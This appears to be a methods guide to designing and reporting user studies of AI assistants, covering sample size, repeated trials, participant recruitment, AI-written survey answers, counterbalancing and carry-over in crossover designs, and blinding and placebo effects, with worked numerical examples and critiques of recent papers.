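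The exaggeration comes from selection. If researchers published all ten studies, the average of their estimates would be about right. But significant results are easier to publish, and within a paper researchers tend to discuss the outcomes that were significant. Consistent with this, Ortloff and colleagues found that CHI papers with smaller samples tended to report larger effects, with correlations of −0.29 for between-subjects designs and −0.24 for within-subjects designs. Researchers also have good reason to use small samples when they expect large effects, so this pattern doesn't prove selection. Still, a reader who sees "d = 1.1, p = 0.03" from 20 people should expect a considerably smaller effect in the next study.

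### Trials do not replace people

Researchers with few participants often have each of them do many trials, which helps only up to a point. Twelve people who complete 20 tasks with each of two assistants produce 480 scores, but all of them come from the same twelve people.

Suppose n people each complete m trials in each of two conditions. People differ in how much they gain from the better assistant, and the standard deviation of these true individual gains is τ. Each score also contains noise with standard deviation σ, because some tasks go well and others badly. Averaging m trials shrinks the noise in one person's two averages, so the variance of that person's difference is τ² + 2σ²/m. Averaging over n people divides this by n:

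variance of the estimated effect = τ²/n + 2σ²/(nm)

More trials reduce the second term but do not change the first. With τ = 0.6, σ = 1 and 12 people, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is 0.44 with one trial per condition, 0.20 with 20 trials and still 0.17 with a thousand. With a thousand trials, the researchers would know almost exactly how much each of these 12 people gains, but they would still be unsure how much other people gain.

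The next table spreads the same 240 trials per condition over different numbers of people.

| People | Trials per person in each condition | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 24 | 10 | 0.15 |
| 48 | 5 | 0.13 |
| 240 | 1 | 0.10 |

If everyone gained the same amount, τ would be zero, and collecting more trials from each person would be as useful as recruiting more people. That assumption is reasonable for some basic facts about vision but poor for AI assistants, which may help a hesitant writer a lot and annoy a confident one.

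The same applies to tasks. If all participants plan the same three trips, adding participants will not show whether assistant A is better at planning other trips.

### Counting judgements as participants

The error becomes serious when researchers analyse the trials as if each came from a different person. In the example with 12 people and 20 trials, they would calculate a standard error of 0.10 when the real one is 0.20. If the two assistants were equally good on average, they would still find a significant difference about 32% of the time.

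Papers in good venues sometimes treat repeated judgements by the same person as independent. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents a method that describes in plain words what a training process rewards a model for. The paper tests the method in two studies with Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. In one, 20 people made 400 judgements about which of four descriptions fitted a set of model responses. In the other, 16 people made 480 choices about which of four candidate responses best matched a reference. The reported tests and margins of error treat these as 400 and 480 independent observations.

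Treating judgements from the same person as independent underestimates the variance of their mean, and the error grows as that person's judgements become more similar. If each person makes m judgements and the correlation between them is ρ, the variance is too small by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 30 judgements per person, a correlation of only 0.05 gives a factor of 2.45, so 480 judgements carry about as much information as 196 independent ones.

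The true correlation is unknown here, but we can see which findings depend on it. In the second study, participants chose the response based on the new method 35.6% of the time and the response based on its closest rival 27.1% of the time. If the choices are independent, the margin of error on this 8.5-point lead is about 7 points. With a correlation of 0.05, it rises to about 11 points, so the lead could be due to chance. The 19-point lead over another rival would still be statistically significant, as would the main result of the first study, in which people picked the right description 39.9% of the time when guessing would give 25%. Chen and colleagues may well be right about their method, but the evidence that it beats its closest rival is weaker than the 8.5-point lead suggests.

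The simplest fix is to average each person's scores within each condition and analyse the 12 or 16 differences. A mixed model is a more flexible alternative that estimates the average effect together with the variation between people and, if needed, between tasks. It also allows for unequal numbers of trials. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) used a "crossed" mixed model for a similar kind of judgement. This type suits data in which each person judges many items and many people judge each item. Participants saw images that strongly activated a feature inside one AI model and chose which of two other sets of images came from the matching feature in another. The odds of a correct choice were 2.75 times as high for features that were well matched according to the paper's score as for a control set.

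A mixed model can also be set up wrongly. A common version includes a random intercept, which allows some people to give higher scores than others in every condition, but assumes that everyone gains equally from the better assistant. It therefore leaves out τ, the source of the original problem. If each person tries both conditions several times, the model should also include a random slope, which lets the effect of the condition vary from person to person.

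### Who takes part

Colleagues, friends and relatives are the easiest people to recruit, but they are a poor choice for anything beyond a rehearsal. They may know which assistant is the new one, and they want the study to succeed. If four of 12 participants rate the new assistant 1.5 points higher out of loyalty, the average rises by half a point. Colleagues who build such systems also know how to word a request, so they will get through tasks where other users would get stuck. That could hide the advantage of an assistant that handles vague requests well.

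Students are the traditional alternative. In Caine's count, 19% of the studies that gave this information used only students. This is fine if the assistant is for students, but when they stand in for experts, the results can be biased in either direction. A law student may gain more than a lawyer from an assistant that drafts contracts, because the lawyer already knows what to write. But the student may also accept a clause that the lawyer would have rejected, which would make the assistant look harmful for lawyers even though they would use it safely. Researchers can check for this bias by including a few experts and comparing their results with the students', although such a small group will reveal only a large difference.

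Crowdworkers are more varied than students and cheap enough to recruit by the hundred, but they are practised at taking part in studies, and the payment gives them a reason to finish quickly. Many papers treat them as ordinary users without checking whether they are. Peters and Carman point out that people with a background in computing respond differently to explanations from AI systems, and recommend asking participants about that background. In studies of assistants, it is also worth asking how often participants already use chatbots, because random assignment cannot make a sample of heavy users represent people who have never tried one.

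### Answers written by AI

A newer problem with online samples is that the answers may not come from the participants. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) report that 34% of the people they surveyed on an online recruitment platform said they had used a language model to help them answer open-ended survey questions. The model-written answers they examined were more alike and more positive than answers people had written before ChatGPT. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, Westwood (2025) describes a program that fills in whole surveys by itself. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, the trick questions that researchers use to catch careless participants.

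The usual checks on data quality were designed to catch lazy participants. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, recruited 100 people through the platform Prolific and removed anyone who finished in under five minutes or wrote random or irrelevant comments. These checks are sensible, but they don't catch a chatbot that writes relevant comments or a program that waits five minutes before submitting.

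When participants use AI to answer for them in a comparison of two assistants, the direction of the error depends on how the AI answers. If it rates both assistants alike in 20% of the responses, the measured difference shrinks by a fifth, and the study needs about 56% more people to keep its power. If it guesses from the questions which result the researchers want and answers to match, it can create a difference. In a study of whether people feel understood by a language model, answers written by another language model don't show how people feel.

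No check is reliable, but some are harder to evade than others. Researchers can record typing and pasting during the task and compare participants' answers with what happened in the conversation. They can also ask participants afterwards whether they used AI, and promise to pay them either way. For an important claim, the best option is probably to repeat part of the study in person or on a video call. If 40 people in a room give clearly different results from 400 online, the researchers should find out why before they publish the online results.

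### Reading a result that shows no difference

The study by Gong and colleagues is also a useful example of a null result, because the researchers reported their power analysis. They tested techniques for improving a model's theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes, wants or feels. These techniques had raised scores on standard tests, in which a model reads a story and answers multiple-choice questions. The researchers wanted to know whether people who talked to the models would notice a difference.

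Each participant chose a personal topic, such as a break-up or trouble sleeping, and had a three-round conversation about it. In each round they ranked anonymous replies from the original model and its modified versions. Fifty people ranked four versions of GPT-4o, and another 50 ranked five versions of the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. For GPT-4o, average ranks ranged from 2.43 to 2.56, compared with the 2.5 expected from random ranking. Neither group showed a significant preference (p = 0.52 and p = 0.94).

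Gong and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 if people's rankings cancel out and 1 if everyone gives the same order. They planned to detect a W of 0.10, which requires 37 people for four versions and 30 for five, and they recruited 50 for each. They also note that their sample is larger than most at CHI, but the power analysis is a better justification for its size. The observed values of W were 0.015 and 0.004, both below the average of about 0.02 that random rankings from 50 people would produce, so there was no sign of a shared preference.

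A W of 0.10 is easier to interpret as a preference rate. Suppose 50 people each give one overall ranking of four versions, and one version is better than the other three. The study would have 80% power if participants preferred that version to each of the others about two-thirds of the time, but only about 30% power if they preferred it 60% of the time. The result therefore makes a strong shared preference unlikely, but the study could easily have missed a modest one, even though many developers would be very happy with a 60% win rate.

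Gong and colleagues suggest that the differences may be too subtle for people to perceive. But W measures agreement, so it could also be low because participants had strong but conflicting preferences. If half strongly preferred one version and half strongly preferred another, their rankings would cancel out. The comments suggest some of this, as the researchers point out: some people liked a reply that acknowledged their feelings first, and others wanted a short list of things to do. The design may also have hidden benefits that build over several turns, such as a version gradually coming to understand someone better, because after each round all the versions continued the same conversation from the reply the participant had ranked first.

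The paper's main text says that current techniques do not yet substantially improve the experience people report, which fits the data. The data do not fit the conflicting claim in an appendix that the study shows the improvements are "perceptible and valuable".

To show that two versions are practically equal, researchers have to decide beforehand which differences would be too small to matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that range. Suppose they would ignore any win rate between 45% and 55%, and each person chooses once between the two versions. They would need nearly 400 people for a margin of error of 5 points either way, so even with that many, the interval would fit inside the range only if the observed split were almost exactly even.

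## Ordering the conditions and separating practice from benefit

Having every participant use both assistants can cut the number of participants from 128 to 34. But participants will have practised the task by the time they use the second assistant, and the first may have changed how they work or what they expect.

### What changes from one round to the next

A practice effect is a change in performance that comes from repeating the task, regardless of the condition. In the trip-planning example, someone who has planned one weekend knows where to look for train times and luggage fees, and plans the next one faster whichever assistant they use.

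Fatigue has the opposite effect to practice. *MAESTRO* (Lee, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot for booking cinema tickets in sessions of about 90 minutes, with up to eight bookings and four questionnaires per person. By the last booking, a tired participant may accept the first tolerable showing, and the result would count against the chatbot used in that round.

Contrast between conditions mainly distorts ratings. An assistant that asks three questions before it starts may seem thoughtful to participants who have just used one that asked nothing and got the dates wrong, but slow to those who have just used one that guessed correctly.

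Carry-over of strategies is the hardest problem to remove. For example, assistant A might ask a participant about budget, dates and walking distance. In the next round, the participant includes all three in the first message to assistant B, which then produces a much better plan than it would have for a newcomer. The improvement is attributed to B, even though it came from a habit the participant learned from A.

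Balancing the order of conditions deals well with practice and fatigue, which depend on how many rounds a person has done, but only partly with contrast and carry-over, which depend on which condition came before.

### The bias of a fixed order

Suppose four assistants are equally good, everyone tries them in the same order, and practice reduces the number of actions by 10% with each repetition. If the first plan takes 100 actions, the next three take 90, 81 and about 73. The fourth assistant appears to require 27% fewer actions than the first, but the difference comes entirely from practice. A developer who tested three old versions and then the new one would see what looked like steady progress. No analysis of the data could separate the effect of the assistant from the effect of practice, because everyone used the fourth assistant in the fourth round.

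Some research questions call for a fixed order of conditions. Chang and colleagues had some participants try each question alone before using a chatbot. With the chatbot, these participants corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. Some of those corrections may come from looking at the question again, and a group that attempted each question twice without AI would show how many. Answering first may also change how people use the chatbot, as the researchers suspected.

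### Practising first, then balancing

Practice rounds reduce the problem before the comparison starts. They work best with a stopping criterion, such as continuing until two consecutive rounds differ by less than 10%. Suppose people need 100 actions for their first plan, then 80, 72, 68, 67, 66, 66 and 66. Without practice rounds, the four conditions cover the first four plans, and the last condition looks 32% better than the first. With the criterion, practice ends after four rounds, and the remaining difference is about 1%. Participants should practise without either assistant or equally with each, since practice with only one would favour it. Extra rounds tire people, so researchers need an upper limit and a rule for anyone who never meets the criterion.

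Lee and colleagues sensibly gave people a warm-up booking before each condition, but sometimes skipped it when the researcher judged someone familiar enough. The amount of practice therefore depended on a judgement that could differ between conditions.

The next step is to vary the order of the conditions. With two conditions, half the participants start with each. *Empirical Research Methods for Human-Computer Interaction* (MacKenzie, Read and Horton, 2023) describes a course in which pairs of students type a phrase on two keyboard layouts, and one student in each pair uses the layouts in reverse order.

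Four conditions have 24 possible orders, too many for most studies to use equally. A Latin square needs only four, with each condition once in every round. The simplest version shifts the sequence along by one (1 2 3 4, then 2 3 4 1, and so on), but then condition 2 comes straight after condition 1 in three of the four orders and never after 3 or 4. If condition 1 is terrible, condition 2 benefits from the contrast every time. A balanced square avoids this:

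| Order | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Third | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Fourth | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Each condition appears once in every round (column), and each of the twelve possible successions, such as condition 1 followed immediately by condition 2, occurs exactly once across the rows. In the example with equally good assistants, every condition now averages about 86 actions, so the false 27% advantage disappears. With three conditions, using all six possible orders achieves the same balance.

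Researchers should number the conditions at random and assign people to the four orders at random in blocks of four. They should also rotate the tasks, because otherwise the easiest trip may always be paired with the same assistant.

The cinema study shows why it is worth checking which condition follows which. Its four conditions were the new chatbot and an ordinary one, each used by text and by voice. The first four orders in its published table put every condition once in each round, but they always alternate between the two chatbots. After the first round, people given these orders therefore always judged one chatbot right after using the other, when any contrast effect was strongest. In these orders, the ordinary chatbot is also always used for the first and third tasks, so balancing the tasks depends on completing all 16 combinations.

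### What small samples do to the balance

If researchers toss a coin for each of 12 participants to decide which of two assistants comes first, the chance of an even split is 23%, and the chance of a 9–3 split or worse is 15%. With a 10% practice effect, a 9–3 split makes one assistant look about 5% better than the other. Researchers should therefore assign orders in blocks rather than one by one.

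A Latin square has a similar problem when the number of participants isn't a multiple of four. With ten people, two of the orders in the table occur three times and two occur twice. At 10% practice per round, the four equal assistants then appear to differ by up to about 4%.

Assigning the same number of people to each order doesn't guarantee balance when that number is one, because people learn at different speeds. Suppose three of four participants don't improve, while the fourth, who follows the order 1 2 4 3, needs 30% fewer actions in each condition than in the one before. That person's improvement alone will make condition 3 look 16% better than condition 1.

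Lee and colleagues calculated that they needed a multiple of 16 participants, but they recruited 36 and analysed 33 after exclusions, so the balance could not be exact. Their main statistical model had no term for the round or the task. With the new chatbot, people's final bookings broke fewer of their firm requirements (p = 0.047), but a small imbalance could determine whether a result this close to the threshold is significant. The finding that people made fewer unsuitable selections along the way is more robust (p = 0.008). Replacing each excluded participant with someone assigned the same order would have kept the balance.

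### Why unequal carry-over survives counterbalancing

In a two-period crossover, half the participants complete two conditions in one order and half in the other. Suppose the conditions are working with AI and working alone. Let μ be the average first-round score for working alone, and let τ be the true benefit of AI. Practice adds p to any second-round score. Working with AI first adds a to the later score for working alone, and working alone first adds b to the later score for working with AI.

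For people who start with AI, the difference between their two scores is

(μ + τ) − (μ + p + a) = τ − p − a

For people who start alone, it is

(μ + p + τ + b) − μ = τ + p + b

The average of the two is τ + (b − a)/2. The practice effect cancels out, but half the difference in carry-over remains. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, prove the same result while allowing the benefit and the carry-over to vary from person to person.

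Now suppose people working alone produce a plan that meets 10 requirements, and an AI assistant raises this to 14. Practice adds 1 requirement. While using the assistant, people also learn to list their constraints in a table before searching. They keep this habit when they later work alone, and it adds 2 more requirements. People who work alone first learn nothing from it beyond ordinary practice.

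| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Apparent benefit of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 14 | 13 | 1 |
| Alone first | 10 | 15 | 5 |

The estimated average benefit is 3 requirements, although the true benefit is 4, and the estimate falls further the more the assistant teaches people. If using the assistant instead makes people worse at working alone, by 2 requirements, the score of 13 becomes 9 and the estimate rises to 5, which overstates the benefit.

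Penn State's statistics course page *Disadvantages* notes that carry-over does not bias the comparison if it is equal in both directions. Two chatbots that teach the same habit can therefore be compared in a crossover, but using a chatbot and working alone are much less likely to have equal carry-over. The balanced square for four conditions reduces the bias but does not remove it. If carry-over lasts one round and depends only on the previous condition, the comparison of any two conditions is off by a quarter of the difference in their carry-over.

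### Whether AI leaves people better or worse at working alone

Recent experiments give different answers, so researchers cannot assume which way the bias goes.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, people worked on 12 fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then three more without it. The AI group solved 57% of the last three, against 74% for the group without AI. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed 43 people from the group without AI and only 6 from the AI group. The AI group may have scored lower simply because it kept more of its weakest members.

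Their second experiment fixed this by selecting people on a test taken before anyone had AI. The gap shrank but remained significant, with the AI group scoring 71% and the group without AI 77%. In a crossover, a loss of 6 percentage points would inflate the estimated benefit of AI by 3 points, assuming that practice otherwise helps equally with and without AI. The loss was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked for answers, who scored 65%. Those who said they had asked for hints scored 76%, about the same as the group without AI. People chose how to use the assistant, so this pattern may partly reflect existing differences between them.

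*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a larger reversal in a school experiment by Bastani and colleagues. About 1,000 students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Access raised practice scores by 48% but lowered later exam scores by 17%.

In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) found no such harm among 1,174 adults in Argentina. Participants diagnosed a business problem with or without an AI assistant, then answered follow-up questions without it. Those who had used AI did no worse on the follow-up questions, and among participants with less education, they did 0.171 standard deviations better than those who had not. But the questions concerned the same business problem, so participants may have remembered the assistant's diagnosis rather than learned a method they could use elsewhere. The gain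 was also much smaller than the 1.242 standard deviations the same group gained while the assistant was available.

The effects of earlier AI use can carry over differently to ratings and performance. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had worked with AI showed no reliable advantage in later rounds without it, but they rated their own success in those rounds higher than people who had never had AI did. A crossover study could therefore estimate AI's effect on performance roughly correctly but give a biased estimate of its effect on how successful people feel.

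### Testing for carry-over and waiting it out

Statisticians advise against testing whether carry-over differs and keeping only the first round if it does. The carry-over test compares different people, so it loses the precision that makes a crossover attractive. Liu and Zhang illustrate this with a survey experiment in which 453 people answered questions about "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" on a three-point scale. The first round alone could reliably detect an effect of 0.20 points. The carry-over test could reliably detect only a gap of 0.34 points, so a smaller gap could seriously bias the results without being noticed.

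Choosing the analysis after seeing the test also makes the confidence interval misleading. In simulations based on the same survey, the 95% intervals from this two-step procedure contained the true effect 92% of the time when there was no gap and 43% of the time when the gap was 0.19 points. Senn notes in *Viewpoint: Do not resurrect the two-stage procedure* that researchers still use the procedure more than 30 years after a paper by Peter Freeman exposed the problem.

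Medical researchers prefer to prevent carry-over with a washout, a gap between treatments that lets the first wear off. For a drug, they may wait five times as long as the body takes to clear half the dose. A break can relieve fatigue and perhaps weaken a contrast between two assistants, but knowledge of a useful method doesn't wear off the way a drug does. Penn State warns that what participants learn in the first period may affect them permanently.

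Researchers can also discard the first results after each switch between conditions. *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials*, on single-patient trials, calls this an analytic washout and says it relies on an untestable assumption about how long carry-over lasts. In a study of an AI assistant, dropping the first plan after each switch might remove the effects of confusion about new buttons, but not the effects of a habit of listing constraints.

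Adding a third round can make carry-over measurable. *Extension of Grizzle's Classic Crossover Design* proposes repeating one of the two treatments, so one group might work with AI once and then alone twice, while the other works alone once and then with AI twice. If too many people leave before the third round, the first two still form an ordinary crossover. This design would suit short tasks better than a session that already lasts 90 minutes.

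### Paying for separate groups

The first round of a crossover is a valid between-subjects experiment, because participants have not yet been through another condition. In the trip example, it gives the correct benefit of 4 requirements. However, the first round alone is less precise than the full crossover. A crossover with 34 people has 80% power to detect an effect of d = 0.5, but its first round has only 17 people per group, which gives about 29% power.

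A useful compromise is to have everyone complete the same first round without an assistant, then randomly assign them to one of the two assistants and use their scores from that round to adjust for differences in skill. Everyone then has the same experience of the task when the conditions begin. The table shows roughly how many participants each design needs in total to detect d = 0.5 with 80% power.

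| Correlation between a person's scores | Everyone tries both | Separate groups, adjusted for a first round | Separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52 | 124 | 128 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 96 | 128 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 48 | 128 |

The amount of carry-over that justifies the extra participants depends on the claim. Willan and Pater (1986), in *Carryover and the two-period crossover clinical trial*, calculated when a crossover loses its advantage in power and concluded that the required carry-over was often too large to be likely. *Using the Maximum Test Statistic in the Two-Period Crossover Clinical Trial* gives their threshold as 2 − √(2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between a person's scores. The crossover is more powerful as long as carry-over, as a share of the true effect, is below this threshold. With ρ = 0.5, the threshold is 1, so carry-over would have to be as large as the true effect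 to remove the crossover's advantage.

In the trip example, carry-over is half the benefit, well below that threshold. A crossover would therefore be more likely than separate groups of the same total size to show that AI helps, but it would understate the benefit by a quarter. That may be acceptable for a claim that AI helps at all, but not for deciding whether the help is worth its price. The threshold also assumes that carry-over shrinks the estimate. If using AI makes people worse at working alone afterwards, part of the benefit measured in a crossover may come from that harm.

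Survey research is somewhat reassuring about how large carry-over usually is. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2026), in *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, repeated six classic political science experiments with 13,163 US adults. Measuring people more than once consistently shrank the estimated effects (by about 20%, according to Liu and Zhang), but precision improved enough that they still recommend repeated measurement for many purposes. However, people probably learn less from reading a differently worded question than from spending an hour with a capable assistant, so carry-over in AI studies could be considerably larger.

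Researchers who keep the crossover can report how large the carry-over gap would have to be to overturn their result. Liu and Zhang give a formula for this. If t is the estimated benefit divided by its standard error, the result stops being significant at the 5% level once a gap that inflates the benefit reaches 2(1 − 1.96/|t|) times the estimate. For an estimate of 3 requirements with a standard error of 1, that is about 2.1 requirements. Readers can then judge whether an hour with the assistant could plausibly make people that much worse at planning alone.

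A crossover with good practice rounds seems reasonable for comparing two versions of the same assistant. For comparing AI with no AI, separate groups are usually safer, preferably with a shared first round, and they are essential if the claim is about what people learn.

### First impressions within a single condition

Order matters even when a participant uses only one system, because an early mistake can affect how people see what follows. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed 111 people the same 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, with labels that supposedly came from an image classifier. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong. Half the participants saw all the correct labels first, and the other half saw the errors first. They rated their trust after every five photographs.

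The order clearly affected participants who had studied entomology. Those who saw the errors first trusted the system less on average, and their trust barely recovered when the labels became correct. One of them noticed the improvement but found the earlier misidentifications "too scandalous" to forgive. Those who saw the correct labels first started with high trust and lowered it as errors appeared. At the end, the two groups gave different estimates of the system's accuracy, even though they had seen the same labels.

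Novices trusted the system in both orders and overestimated its accuracy, probably because they could not spot the errors. The effect on experts was less clear in a longer trust questionnaire at the end, where the overall difference between the orders narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). The experiment also put every error in one block, so the scattered mistakes of a real assistant would probably have a smaller effect.

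*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes a later experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw a system's strengths early relied on it too much and made more errors. People who saw its weaknesses early made fewer errors but underestimated the system. Researchers who measured only trust would therefore disagree with those who measured only errors about which order was better for users.

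These experiments concern the order of outputs from one system, so they are only indirect evidence about what happens when people switch between two. But they show that the order of tasks within each condition needs as much care as the order of the conditions. If the hardest trip always comes first, expert users may rate an assistant lower for the rest of the session. Researchers should rotate the tasks and record when each serious error occurred, because if the first task happens to go badly for two or three people in a study of 12, the assistant's average rating can drop noticeably.

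### What a paper has to report

Readers need more than the statement "We counterbalanced the order" to rule out order effects. Even reports of medical trials, where crossovers have a long history, often omit this information. Li, Yu and colleagues (2015), in *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, examined 83 crossover trials of treatments for glaucoma and raised eye pressure. Only 14% discussed carry-over, and 19% gave the results of the first period separately.

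The reporting guideline by Dwan, Li and colleagues (2019), in *CONSORT 2010 statement: extension to randomised crossover trials*, asks researchers to justify the crossover, describe the periods and any washout, and explain why carry-over should be negligible. For a study of AI assistants, a reader needs:

- every order the researchers used, how they assigned people to it, and how many people in each order remain in the analysis
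- the number of practice rounds in each condition, the rule for ending them, and the length of any breaks
- the order of the tasks and which tasks went with which condition
- the average result for each condition in each round, with a measure of spread
- whether the analysis accounts for the round, and whether the researchers decided this before seeing the data
- the reason for expecting equal carry-over, and how large a gap would change the conclusion

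The averages by round are the most useful item and take up very little space. In the trip example, the overall means show only that people met 14.5 requirements with AI and 11.5 alone. With all four averages, readers can see that the benefit was 4 requirements in the first round and 2 in the second, and can ask what people retained from using the assistant after it was switched off.

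## Hiding the condition from participants and raters

Blinding can keep participants from knowing which of two assistants the researchers built. Balancing the order of the assistants doesn't do this. Blinding can apply to everyone who could influence the result, and it can be partial, with each person knowing some things about a condition but not others.

### Whom to blind, and from what

| Person | How knowing the condition can bias the result | What researchers can usually hide |
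|---|---|---|
| Participant | Gives kinder ratings, tries harder or gives up sooner | The assistant's name, its maker, which version is new and what the researchers expect |
| Experimenter | Explains one assistant more warmly, or steps in sooner when it gets stuck | Which assistant is running, if software assigns it |
| Outcome rater | Gives unclear work the benefit of the doubt in one condition | Nearly everything, often including whether the participant had AI at all |
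| Analyst | Excludes awkward cases from one condition and keeps them in the other | Which group is which, until the analysis is fixed |

Participants can be unaware of one fact about the condition and still know others. In the trip-planning study, a researcher might call the assistants "Blue" and "Green" but mention that the team has just finished building Blue. Participants still don't know which model they are using, but they know which one is new, who made it and probably which one is supposed to do better. Readers need to know who was unaware of which facts, so "double-blind" is a poor description of a study.

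### Demand characteristics and expectancy effects

Demand characteristics are cues from which participants can guess the result the researcher hopes for. The psychologist Martin Orne, who defined the term in 1959, included the instructions, the procedure, the experimenter's manner and rumours about the study. Many participants want the study to succeed and try to produce the hoped-for result, but some resent the experimenter and try to prevent it.

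An expectancy effect comes from what a participant believes about the system. Someone who thinks an assistant is the most advanced available may read a vague plan charitably, or keep rewording a request they would otherwise have abandoned. This can happen even if they don't know what the researchers want and nobody will see their answers.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An anonymous online form makes participants less tempted to please the researcher, but it doesn't change their belief in the assistant. Hiding the assistant's name and reputation addresses that belief, but an experimenter who smiles whenever a participant praises assistant A can still influence the answers.

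Demand characteristics can produce results even when participants have not experienced the system. *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024) describes a thought experiment about a known illusion in virtual reality, in which people feel that a virtual body is their own. Participants could infer the hypothesis from the design, and they gave answers that fitted it without experiencing the illusion. Researchers comparing two assistants could run a similar check cheaply by describing the assistants and the procedure to 30 people who will never use either, then asking them to fill in the questionnaire as they think a participant would. If these people's ratings show the same gap between the assistants as the real participants' ratings, the real ratings are weak evidence about the assistants.

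### Preferences between identical products

In *Yours is Better!*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) measured how far people favour an interviewer's product. They conducted 450 short interviews with men in Bangalore, India. In 200 of these, the participant watched the same music video on two identical phones after the interviewer said of one, "this phone uses my new player". The video looked better on her phone to 103 participants and better on the other phone to 41, while 56 saw no difference. Among those with a preference, the ratio was 2.5 to 1 in favour of her phone.

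The ratio was 5 to 1 (35 people against 7) when a foreign researcher interviewed auto rickshaw drivers through a translator, and 2.1 to 1 (19 against 9) when the interviewer was local. The difference in this experiment could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Drivers interviewed through the translator also faced two people instead of one, so the interviewer's foreignness was not the only difference.

The bias persisted even when one video was obviously worse. The remaining 250 participants compared the normal video with a copy that had half the frame rate and less than a fifth of the resolution in each direction. When the interviewer claimed neither phone, 4 of 50 drivers preferred the bad copy. When the local interviewer said the bad copy was playing on her new player, 18 of 50 preferred it. With the foreign interviewer, 27 preferred the bad copy and only 19 preferred the good one. University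 students were harder to sway, but the number who preferred the bad copy still rose from 1 in 50 to 10 in 50.

Many participants gave detailed reasons. One student praised the "better frame rate" of a video that was identical to the other. Dell and colleagues conclude that people seemed to believe what they said. That may be right, although anyone asked "Why?" has to give some reason. We also can't determine from the experiment which mechanism was at work, because "my new player" contains both a demand cue ("my") and a reason to expect better quality ("new").

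Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, tested the effect of calling a product "new" without also calling it "my" product. Each of 48 people compared two mice, two keyboards, two search engines and two chatbots. The products in each pair differed only in cosmetic features, such as colour, and in whether they were labelled "old" or "new". The researchers counterbalanced the labels, the cosmetic versions and the order. In the comparison with the strongest effect, 77% of people preferred the product labelled "new" (95% interval about 63% to 87%).

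Ratings moved less than preferences did. The "new" label raised ratings of the search engine by up to 7.1%. For the chatbots, ratings followed people's preferences rather than the label, and people rated the chatbot they preferred up to 11.6% higher than the other, although the two were identical.

A label this strong could lead a developer to release the worse version of an assistant. Suppose only 40% of users would prefer the new version in a blind test. If the word "new" multiplies the odds of choosing that version by as much as it did in the 77% result, about 69% will prefer it when they see the label.

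### Sham AI

Researchers can isolate the effect of expectations by telling participants that an AI is helping them when no AI is present. Human-computer interaction researchers borrowed this method, and the term "placebo", from medicine.

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, analysed data from 75 people who attempted 40 word puzzles without support and 40 with an "AI" that supposedly read their stress from a webcam and adjusted the difficulty. In fact, no system was adjusting the difficulty. Participants expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it. In an earlier experiment with 255 people in separate groups, expectations and later self-ratings rose significantly when the supposed AI reacted to participants' errors, but not when it reacted to their stress.

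Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, found that describing an AI negatively is not a good way to cancel participants' optimism about it. They had 64 people identify letters that flashed on a screen, with a sham AI switched on or off. They told about half of them that the AI had lowered earlier users' performance and increased their stress. Participants still expected to do better with the AI. In a follow-up with 90 people, some had to pass a comprehension test on the negative description. These participants no longer expected more correct answers with the AI, but still expected to be faster and do better overall.

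von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, provide the best evidence on the other side. In their study, 28 people, nearly all students in technical fields, clicked on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. The task relied on Fitts' law, a well-tested formula that predicts how long it takes to hit a target from its size and distance, so the researchers could measure pointing performance precisely. In one condition, they claimed that machine learning was steadying the cursor. In another, they attached a fake sensor to the participant's free hand. Expected performance rose from 3.6 to about 5.6 on a 7-point scale, and then nothing much happened.

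The table compares the outcomes of these experiments, including a text-entry experiment from the 2024 paper on demand characteristics in which participants believed that a keyboard was developed through research.

| Study | What people believed | Judgements after use | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, 75 people | An AI adapts the puzzles to their stress | Rated their own performance higher | 61.2% of puzzles solved, against 60.8% |
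| Kloft and colleagues, 64 people | An AI adapts the pace of the task | Thought they had got more right | 7 milliseconds faster, and 90.1% correct against 89.4% |
| von Felten and colleagues, 28 people | An AI supports the mouse | No reliable difference in workload or usability | No reliable difference in speed or errors |
| Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock, 48 people | This mouse or keyboard is the new one | Tended to prefer the "new" one | 9.7% fewer missed clicks, and up to 7.2% lower typing error rates |
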